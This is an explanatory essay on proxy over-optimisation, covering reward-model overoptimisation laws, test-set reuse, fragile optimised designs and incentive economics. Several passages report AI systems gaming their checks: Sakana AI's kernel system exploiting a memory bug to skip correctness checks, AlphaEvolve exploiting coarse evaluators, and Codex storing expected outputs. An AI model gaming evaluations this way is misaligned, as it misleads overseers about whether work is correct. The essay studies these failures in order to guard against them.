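When errors are heavy-tailed, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its chance of a value above x shrinks much faster.

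If quality and error are both standard normal, a candidate that scores 20 most likely got 10 from each, because two values of 10 are far more likely than one of 20 and one near zero. The result changes if quality remains normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. An error above 20 then occurs once in 8,000 attempts, while a quality above 10 occurs about once in 10²³, so almost every candidate that scores 20 has ordinary quality and a huge error.

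Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose someone accepts only candidates that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the accepted candidates approaches the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without limit.

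The pass rate of a test suite cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. A measured speed-up has no upper limit, and a broken timer could make a program appear a thousand times faster. A loop that optimises speed therefore needs better protection against extreme measurement errors than one that counts passing tests.

Light-tailed error is also not enough to ensure that quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues describe a check that is exact except for candidates whose quality is within 1 of the average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to these mediocre candidates. The paper says expected quality approaches 0 as the bar rises, but the limit seems to be 1, because a candidate at the top of the mediocre range needs a smaller error to clear a high bar than one at the bottom. Expected quality stops growing in either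 case, so their point stands.

### Reward models in 2022

The best-known measurements of such a reversal come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They studied reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's score as the check when training chatbots.

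Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and his colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the large model had ranked. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against one of the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

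They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's weights instead. To measure how far each method had moved the chatbot from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the original probability of an answer x and P(x) is its probability after optimisation, then

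KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised chatbot's answers, of the natural logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

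- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it is lost. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. At a thousand answers, 95% of the peak gain remains, and it would take about 24 million to lose all of it. The gold score falls slowly under best-of-n because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the last one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so KL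 divergence is not a reliable way to compare how much the two methods have optimised.

Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more.

If the errors had been independent of quality and normally distributed, a higher score would always have meant higher expected quality, as in the table. The gold score fell, so the errors cannot have been both. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in two open reward models, so they suspect that error and quality are related. Answers whose scores are much too high may also tend to be bad, as with the fakes.

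These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the values of α and β are now of historical interest, but the shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model, and that it fits much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

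Gao and his colleagues found no neat law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

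σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first part, √(2K), grows like the values in the table, because the highest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 log n). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the limit stops rising, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify anything better. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly, since doubling the limit takes roughly the fourth power of their number, or about a trillion instead of a thousand.

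The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. An upper limit can explain why a gain levels off, but not why it turns into a loss.

### Running out of room

A proxy can also become harmful without any random error, because resources are limited. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Neither x nor y can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20.

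If x and y both start at 2, the true value is 4. As x increases, y can stay at 2 until x reaches 4, where the resources are used up (16 + 4 = 20) and the true value is 6. After that, x can rise only if y falls. The proxy is highest at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value has dropped to 4.25. If x and y had both started at 3, the true value would have ended lower than it began.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain over-optimisation in much the same way. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy reward and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and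 continue along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The same can happen at each later face.

This explains why the true reward is more likely to drop when the two rewards point further apart and when optimisation goes on longer, and why it often doesn't drop at all. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids with randomly chosen rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for coding agents.

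Neth asks when this kind of optimisation does harm. He starts from a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If every feature of the world uses up resources and the proxy leaves some features out, then maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lowest possible values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition under which this is costly, but Neth objects that it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions:

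- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

Security is a plausible example of an omitted feature in software. If an agent works on a bank's existing program, Actual Balance probably holds, because the program has some security now and the bank would be worse off with none. If the agent starts from an empty folder, there is no security to lose, so the condition fails and even an insecure program may be an improvement.

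Neth's result applies only in the long run, once the loop has traded away everything the proxy ignores. A loop that stops the first time its tests pass may finish long before then, but one told to make a program as fast as possible has no such stopping point.

### Stopping early

If true quality rises and then falls during training, the obvious remedy is to stop training near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for doing this without observing the true reward. The developer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. During training, she tracks how much the proxy gains per unit of change in behaviour, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate for moving directly in the proxy's direction.

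The rule works on Neth's example. The proxy and the true value point 45 degrees apart, and sin 45° is 0.71. Until the resources run out, each unit of movement adds one unit of x. After that, the path has to bend, and each unit of movement adds only 0.24, which is below 0.71. The rule therefore stops the process at the bend, where the true value is 6, the highest on the path.

With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most of them would still be rising. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody knows how to measure the angle between a test suite and what a customer wants, so for coding agents the rule supports stopping early but can't be used to calculate when.

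Developers who train language models often penalise KL divergence instead, to keep the model close to its starting point. In experiments by Gao and his colleagues, the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it.

The penalty can also fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues construct policies that give outputs scoring above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more. As t grows, the change affects so few outputs that the KL divergence approaches zero, and the average quality need not improve. They proved that such policies exist but did not show that training would find them.

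Neth suggests a simpler approach of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. But somebody has to notice the decline, and the harm may be delayed. In machine learning, people usually score each version on a held-out test and stop when that score begins to fall. The agent never sees this test, but the result of the loop depends on it, and each further use makes the test a little less reliable.

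### How a test set wears out

Any fixed set of test items has quirks, so a score on it combines real ability with luck. Each reported score reveals a little about those quirks, and anyone who uses the scores to decide what to try next begins to fit the quirks.

Choosing the highest score overstates the result only slightly if all the candidates exist before anyone sees a score. With k candidates and n test items, luck then raises the best score by an amount that grows only as √(log k / n). The overstatement can be much greater if later candidates depend on earlier scores, as Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning contests with public leaderboards.

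Suppose a contestant has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and knows nothing about them. She submits 400 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. She throws away the sheets that scored below 50%, which leaves about 200. She then submits a new sheet that gives, for each question, the majority answer among those 200.

Each surviving sheet has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any one question, because she kept only sheets that scored well. The majority vote combines these slight advantages from 200 sheets, so the final sheet scores about 64%, though it would score 50% on new questions. Resubmitting the best of her 400 sheets would have scored about 55%. The majority vote's false advantage grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, so four times as many submissions double it.

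Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Most answer sheets filled in by coin toss then leave the reported score unchanged, so the contestant can't tell which ones to keep.

*The reusable holdout* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposed a filter between the analyst and the held-out data. For each score the analyst requests, the filter computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the filter returns no more scores. In a simulation with random labels, a worthless classifier scored over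 60% accuracy on an ordinary held-out set, but the filter correctly showed about 50%.

### One suite, run hundreds of times

An agent that runs a suite of 1,000 tests 400 times overnight is much like this contestant. As with the contestant, each result influences the next version, so the code can come to fit the quirks of the suite. But the formula √(k/n) doesn't apply to the agent, and can give a figure that is too high or too low.

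An estimate of the overstatement based only on scores can be far too low, because the agent sees more than a score. A typical failure report names the test and shows the expected output. Similarly, if a quiz contestant got her first answer sheet back with every answer marked, she could score 100% on the second. Codex did something similar with its table of stored outputs.

It can also be far too high, because an agent's edits are not random. The contestant's whole gain was spurious, whereas a failed test usually points to a real bug, and fixing the bug helps with other inputs too. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard, so the worst case seems to be rare even among people competing for prizes. Those contestants saw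 only scores, however, so the finding offers limited reassurance about an agent that reads failure reports.

Both papers from 2015 also assume that the test items are a random sample of the cases that matter. Programmers instead write tests for the cases they think of, and they tend to miss the same kinds of case each time. Under √(k/n), quadrupling the number of tests would halve the unearned advantage, but if the tests all check one feature at a time, the extra ones may not catch failures that arise when features are combined.

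The remedies need some adapting, because an agent can't debug a program from a rounded score that seldom changes. The harness could give the agent full failure reports from one test suite, and use a second suite, hidden from the agent, to choose between versions and decide when to stop. It could apply Blum and Hardt's rule to scores on the second suite, so that only clear improvements count.

The second suite would have to be large. The database task in *SpecBench* has only 11 held-out tests, and with so few, enough noise to hide the result of one test would also hide most real differences between versions. Even with a large suite, the chosen version's score will be somewhat too high, because the harness used that suite to choose it. An owner who wants an unbiased score needs tests that neither the agent nor the harness has used.

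## Optimised designs that depend on errors in the model

Fresh tests remove the luck from a winner's score, but not the errors they share with the old tests. Engineers face this problem when they use a computer model, such as a simulation of a bridge or an aircraft, to choose a design. If a design x has true performance f(x), the model returns f(x) + e(x), where the error e(x) depends on the design and is the same on every run. An optimiser looks for designs with a high sum, so it favours designs whose performance the model overestimates as well as designs that are good.

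Averaging 100 independent measurements cuts random error to about a tenth, but averaging 100 runs of the model doesn't reduce e(x), which is the same in every run. Unlike random error, systematic error can also guide a search. Similar designs usually share much of the same error, so if e(x) grows in some direction, each small step that way raises the score. The search can then reach a design that the model gets badly wrong, even if random sampling would almost never have found it.

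Sometimes a fault in the model gives a design a higher score than it deserves. In other cases the model is nearly right, but the design works well only if the model is exactly right. Optimisation tends to produce such fragile designs because a score based on a model of a flawless structure doesn't measure tolerance of flaws, so the optimiser reduces that tolerance to raise the score. Structural and control engineers both encountered this problem in the 1970s.

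### Columns that can buckle in two ways

A thin-walled column under too much load can bend as a whole, or its walls can crumple. If a hollow square tube has a fixed length and is made from a fixed amount of metal, making it wider makes its walls thinner. The load that bends the whole tube rises with the square of the width, while the load that crumples the walls falls with the fourth power. The tube fails at the lower of the two loads, so it is strongest at the width where they are equal. A tube 10% wider could carry 21% more load before bending as a whole, but its walls would crumple at 68% of the load the strongest tube can carry.

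The engineer J. M. T. Thompson argued in 1972 that this kind of optimisation makes structures sensitive to small flaws. A structure can often keep carrying its load after it starts to buckle if the two buckling loads are far apart. But when they coincide, the two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other, and the structure may collapse suddenly at less than its calculated load.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had already worked out how much strength a flaw costs. Let λ be the load as a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load, x the sideways deflection, and ε the size of the flaw relative to some dimension such as the wall thickness. For a structure that buckles equally easily to either side and weakens as it does so, the forces near the buckling load balance roughly when

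(1 − λ)x − bx³ = ε

The remaining stiffness, 1 − λ, pushes the structure back towards straight, and the term bx³ weakens that push as the deflection grows. The left side therefore has a maximum, at x = √((1 − λ)/(3b)). If ε exceeds this maximum, the forces cannot balance and the structure collapses. Setting the maximum equal to ε gives the highest load that the structure can carry:

λ = 1 − cε^(2/3), where c = (27b/4)^(1/3)

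This is Koiter's two-thirds-power law. With c = 1, a flaw of 0.01 lowers the buckling load by 4.6%, and a flaw of 0.001 lowers it by 1%, so making the flaw ten times smaller reduces the loss by less than a factor of five. If the structure buckles more easily to one side, the power is one half, and a flaw of 0.01 lowers the load by 10% when the coefficient is 1.

Real losses can be much larger. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40% of the theoretical load for a perfect dome, and a thin cylinder compressed along its axis can lose four-fifths of its strength. But sensitivity to flaws doesn't always make the optimised design a bad choice. A tube 3% narrower than the optimum would lose 6% of its ideal strength, more than the 4.6% lost to the flaw in the example, and its two buckling loads would still be fairly close. Moving away from the optimum is worthwhile only if the flaws are large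 enough or the coefficient is high enough.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Engineers use margins to describe how much model error a controller can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which a machine's response to commands can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The thermostat with a gain of 0.5, for example, settles as long as its effective gain stays below 2, so its heater could be almost four times as strong as expected. The phase margin is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, as a fraction of a cycle.

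If a controller can measure the machine's full state exactly, the standard optimal design has good margins, meaning that it stays stable even if the machine responds only half as strongly as expected, or much more strongly, or if the response lags by up to a sixth of a cycle. Sensors usually measure only part of the state, with some noise, so the controller needs a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the full state. The combination, called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, is optimal for its model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by a counterexample that this regulator has no guaranteed margins.

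His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a command u:

- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and the only sensor reads x₁ plus noise. The designer chooses a weight q, which sets how much errors matter compared with control effort. The optimal controller multiplies both estimated variables by f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the predicted and actual readings, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

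Now suppose that the real machine responds m times as strongly as the model predicts. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or equivalently m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q and σ both at 60, f and d are both 10, so the loop is unstable if the machine responds over 1% more strongly than expected. It is also unstable if m falls below 0.92. Raising q and σ brings both limits arbitrarily close to 1, so no margin, however small, holds for every LQG regulator. The filter calculates how the machine should have responded to each command. If the real response is stronger, the estimate is wrong, and a controller with high gains reacts strongly to the wrong estimate.

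Engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort, or assumed more disturbance, in the hope of making a controller less sensitive to errors in the model. In Doyle's example, both changes made it more sensitive. Optimality is therefore no evidence of robustness, and the designer has to test each controller's margins separately. Doyle's result doesn't show that every LQG regulator is fragile, and engineers still use them widely.

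### Creatures that swam on free energy

The tube and the controller would work as predicted if the model were exact, but a search can also find outright faults in a simulator. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes about evolutionary programs, which copy designs with random changes and breed from those that score best. They chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

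Karl Sims, who published work on simulated creatures made of blocks in 1994, tried to evolve some that could swim. Some moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This was accurate enough for ordinary movements, but the errors added up for fast ones.

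A frictionless spring shows why. Its energy should stay constant, but the basic Euler method multiplies it at each step by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω the rate of oscillation. A spring that oscillates ten times as fast therefore gains false energy about a hundred times as fast. If twitching has a similar effect, a creature that twitches slightly faster than its parent swims slightly faster, and selection can build up the fault over many generations.

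In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The program gave high scores to landings that put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, which counted as no stress. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he looked at the simulator.

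Fixing one fault in a model often just leads the search to another. Physicists working with William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists saw at once that this was impossible and corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

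Some of the anecdotes involve a poor proxy and no fault in the simulator. Sims also scored creatures on their average speed over land, and the creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so the fault was in the score and not the physics. Building the designs would distinguish the two kinds of fault, because the tower would keep its high score and the twitching swimmer would lose it.

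### What a grid of points can miss

A simulator only approximates the physical world, so some error is unavoidable. A mathematical condition either holds or it doesn't, but a program may check it only approximately. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones become starting points for the next round. The score was typically the quality of the mathematical object that a program found, such as the size of a set that satisfies certain conditions.

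Georgiev and colleagues saw the system exploit loopholes in the evaluators instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function, but a faster wave could still pass. The system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in problems that used them.

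*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to three more problems and leaves the mathematician to design a check that reflects the intended mathematics. It describes a circle-packing check that can subtract a small penalty from the score for numerical instability. Such a penalty makes fragile solutions less likely to win, but it doesn't prove that the winning solution is valid.

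### The speed-ups that Sakana AI had to revise

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. It translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels and used evolutionary search to make them faster. Each kernel had to match the PyTorch version's output within a tolerance, and was scored on how much faster it ran. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that 186 of 250 kernels at least matched PyTorch's speed, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

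Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. Within days the company apologised, saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, has a weakness of this kind. It runs the correct program before the kernel under test, so a kernel could pick up the correct program's results without computing anything (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025).

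For the company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they removed more than 80 tasks they considered faulty.

One kernel ran 51 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The kernel just scaled each row, a shortcut that the PyTorch baseline did not use. The kernel appears to be correct, but its score mostly measures how slow the baseline was.

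The other kernel ran 124 times faster on a task that includes a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The list had only one entry, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier calculations produced, and the kernel used 1 as a fixed value. Its output is right for this task, but the kernel would be useless for a longer list. A fake speed-up can therefore come with correct output, and a stricter correctness test on the same inputs would have caught neither kernel.

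The figure of 1.49 is more believable than 3.13, but it also depends on a judgement about which baselines were inefficient. Lange and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to classify them, and this criterion accounted for most of the excluded tasks.

### What the remedies cost, and whether software has them

Worst-case design scores each candidate by its worst result across a set of possible errors, then picks the candidate with the highest score. A related approach uses probabilities. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* optimises a column with random flaws in its shape and finds that the flaws change the best design significantly. The resulting design is usually worse than the ordinary optimum if the structure has no flaws. Doyle suggested a similar trade for controllers, in which the designer adds fictitious noise when designing the filter and accepts less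 accurate estimates.

Programmers can do something similar by testing code on many kinds of input. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs' shapes and starting values. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on shapes they had not been optimised for, while a more complex one kept its advantage. But such tests cover only the variations somebody thought to include. KernelBench already used random numbers as inputs but didn't vary the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and it accepted a kernel whose parallel threads could read one another's results too early. For an open-ended task, such as building an online shop, nobody can list all the ways real use will differ from the tests.

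A safety margin is simpler. If flaws may reduce a column's strength by 5%, the engineer makes it slightly more than 5% stronger and pays for the extra metal. A thin cylinder that may lose four-fifths of its strength has to be made five times as strong. A margin helps only if the error has a known limit, and no reasonable margin would have covered Feldt's zero force. Software can have margins for quantities such as speed or the number of users it can serve, but usually not for correctness, because a result such as an invoice total is either right or wrong.

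Where possible, replacing an approximate check with an exact one removes the error. Georgiev and colleagues did this for one family of geometric constructions over finite number systems. In three dimensions, one AI system wrote a proof and another translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult to translate, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand. Exact checks can be poor guides for a search, however. In a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched, because it gave partial credit for near misses. It therefore makes sense to search with the smooth score and accept a result only after the exact check.

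Compilers and type checkers check a few properties of a program exactly. Proving that the whole program is correct requires a precise statement of what it should do, which an open-ended task lacks almost by definition. A language model can review anything, but its judgement is another approximation. The reviewers that Lange and colleagues tuned on sets of 30 kernels were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. They used the reviewers only to decide which kernels to run on real hardware, where compiling each kernel takes at least a minute. This is sensible because a bad kernel that gets past the reviewers still has to pass the hardware test.

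The remaining remedy is to limit how far a search can move from tested designs. In optimisation, trust-region methods do this by allowing only steps within a certain radius. After each step, they divide the actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted. If the ratio is low, they shrink the radius, and if it is close to 1, they may enlarge it. This requires many real tests, and the search may never reach a good design that is far away. Missing such designs would be a serious loss in mathematics, where people use AlphaEvolve to find constructions that nobody has tried.

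Nobody has a good measure of the distance between two versions of a program. Changing one character can break a payment system, while renaming a variable in a hundred files changes nothing that a user would notice. A team can still release each change to a small share of users and compare the results with what the tests predicted. This checks the program in real use, but any failure affects those users, and the comparison will miss a fault that causes trouble only months later.

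## What economists learned from paying for measured performance

People, unlike steel columns, change their behaviour in response to how they are tested, so when an employer starts paying for a measured result, that result may no longer indicate what it did before. Economists have studied this since the 1970s and have a theory of how strong a reward should be when the measure behind it is poor.

### Four claims from the 1970s

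Goodhart's law began in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy. British officials had found a fairly steady relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, and hoped to control the money supply by setting interest rates. The relation broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart (2006), writing later about the euro area, said that such regularities "tend to collapse" when officials use them for control. One reason is that banks can easily invent new kinds of financial asset that fall outside the official definition of money.

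People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own claim was different, because it concerned a relation between two quantities. The Bank of England could have measured the money supply perfectly, and the relation between money supply and interest rates could still have broken down. Nobody was being paid to hit a number. Goodhart also qualified his claim with "tend to", which Strathern's version leaves out. In Radix UK's *Big data*, he calls his law a throwaway line in a speech.

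In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more governments rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. His point about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart. When a school drills its pupils for a test, the scores become misleading and the teaching also gets worse.

Robert Lucas's critique of 1976 was aimed at the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. A relation estimated under one policy reflects how people behaved under that policy, and it may change when they respond to another. Suppose output rises 1% above normal for every point of inflation that people did not expect. Under the current policy, inflation tends to halve each year, so people expect half of last year's rate:

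extra output = this year's inflation − ½ × last year's inflation

This equation fits past data well but gives the wrong prediction for a policy of holding inflation at 4% forever. It seems to imply that the policy would raise output by 2% forever. Once people notice that inflation stays at 4%, they expect 4%, and the extra output is zero. The ½ resulted from the old policy and becomes 1 under the new one, so the prediction fails even though nobody cheated and the data were accurate.

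The management scholar Steven Kerr argued from examples rather than statistics in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one, universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their research, and professors respond rationally by neglecting their students.

Kerr's folly is the easiest of the four to find in a coding loop, where an owner tells the agent to continue until the tests pass but hopes for secure software. Lucas's critique applies if the owner trusts the tests because programs that passed them have usually worked. People wrote those programs, and passing the tests may not predict working software when an agent revises its code until it passes.

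### A bonus for one task out of two

Kerr's examples suggest that employers should reward what they hope for, but often nobody can measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what an employer should do when she can measure only some of a job's tasks well. In earlier models with a single task, the main reason to keep bonuses small was risk, since luck affects results and most workers dislike pay that depends on luck. With several tasks, another reason is that a higher reward for one task draws a worker's attention away from the rest. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual assumption that the burden of work depends only on a worker's total effort, not on how she divides it.

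Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week. If she works T hours, her discomfort is (T − 40)²/2. She spends x hours on material that a state test covers and y hours on everything else. The value to her pupils is √(xy), so either kind of teaching is worthless without the other. She doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she agrees when the school asks for 20 hours of each, and the value is 20.

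Now the school adds a bonus for test scores that is worth 1 to her for each hour of test preparation. She works 41 hours and spends all of them on the test, so the value falls to zero. The value would also fall to zero with a bonus of 0.01, though she would work slightly fewer hours.

The best contract in this example is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that such a contract can be optimal, as opponents of test-based incentives in education had argued. The example is extreme because the teacher is exactly indifferent between her tasks. If she got bored with drilling, a small bonus would shift only some of her hours to it. More generally, the right bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

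She can also divide up the work, giving the measurable tasks to somebody with a large bonus and the rest to somebody on a salary. Or she can choose somebody whose own preferences offset the effect of the bonus. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers a company that pursues profit, which it can measure well, and social impact, which it can't. The paper shows that investors may do best with a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then offer strong rewards for profit without distorting how the company uses its resources.

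### The angle between the measure and the value

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, risk and distortion. Risk is the part of the measure that comes from luck, and distortion is the extent to which the measure rewards the wrong mix of work. If we leave out risk, we can calculate the loss from distortion in a few lines of algebra.

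Let a be the list of the worker's efforts on each task. The value of her work is f·a, the sum of her efforts, each multiplied by its worth per unit, f. The measure is g·a, where g is the list of weights it gives the tasks. Her disutility from effort is |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. Her employer pays her a salary plus b times the measure.

- The worker maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2, so she chooses a = bg.
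- The surplus, value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. Her pay drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other.
- The best b is f·g/|g|², which gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
- If the employer could choose the efforts directly, she would set a = f and get |f|²/2.

Dividing the third line by the fourth gives (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²), which is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. This is the largest fraction of the ideal surplus that a linear bonus on this measure can capture. It is three quarters at 30 degrees, half at 45 and a quarter at 60.

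Suppose the teacher has three activities: explaining the subject, encouraging curiosity and drilling for the test. The first two are worth 1 per unit of effort and drilling is worth nothing, so f = (1, 1, 0). Test scores respond to explaining and drilling, so g = (1, 0, 1), and the angle between f and g is 60 degrees. Ideally she would put 1 unit of effort into each of the first two, producing a value of 2 at a cost of 1, which leaves a surplus of 1.

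| Bonus b | Explaining | Curiosity | Drilling | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The best bonus is 0.5, and a bonus of 1 reduces the surplus to zero, even though the value column keeps rising. In this model, a strong bonus wastes effort but doesn't make the teaching worse, because the teacher can always work more. Teaching gets worse when her hours are limited or, as in the earlier example, when a bonus redirects hours she would have worked anyway.

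A second measure can help. If the school can observe drilling and subtract it from the score, the combined measure becomes (1, 0, 0), the angle falls to 45 degrees and the fraction rises to half. To get the other half, the school would also have to measure curiosity in some way.

The angle depends on how a teacher's own choices change test scores, compared with how they change her students' education. It has little to do with how well scores and education correlate across schools, since both may be high where parents are rich, which no teacher can affect. Test results can therefore be informative while nobody's pay depends on them, and become much less informative when a school system starts paying teachers by them.

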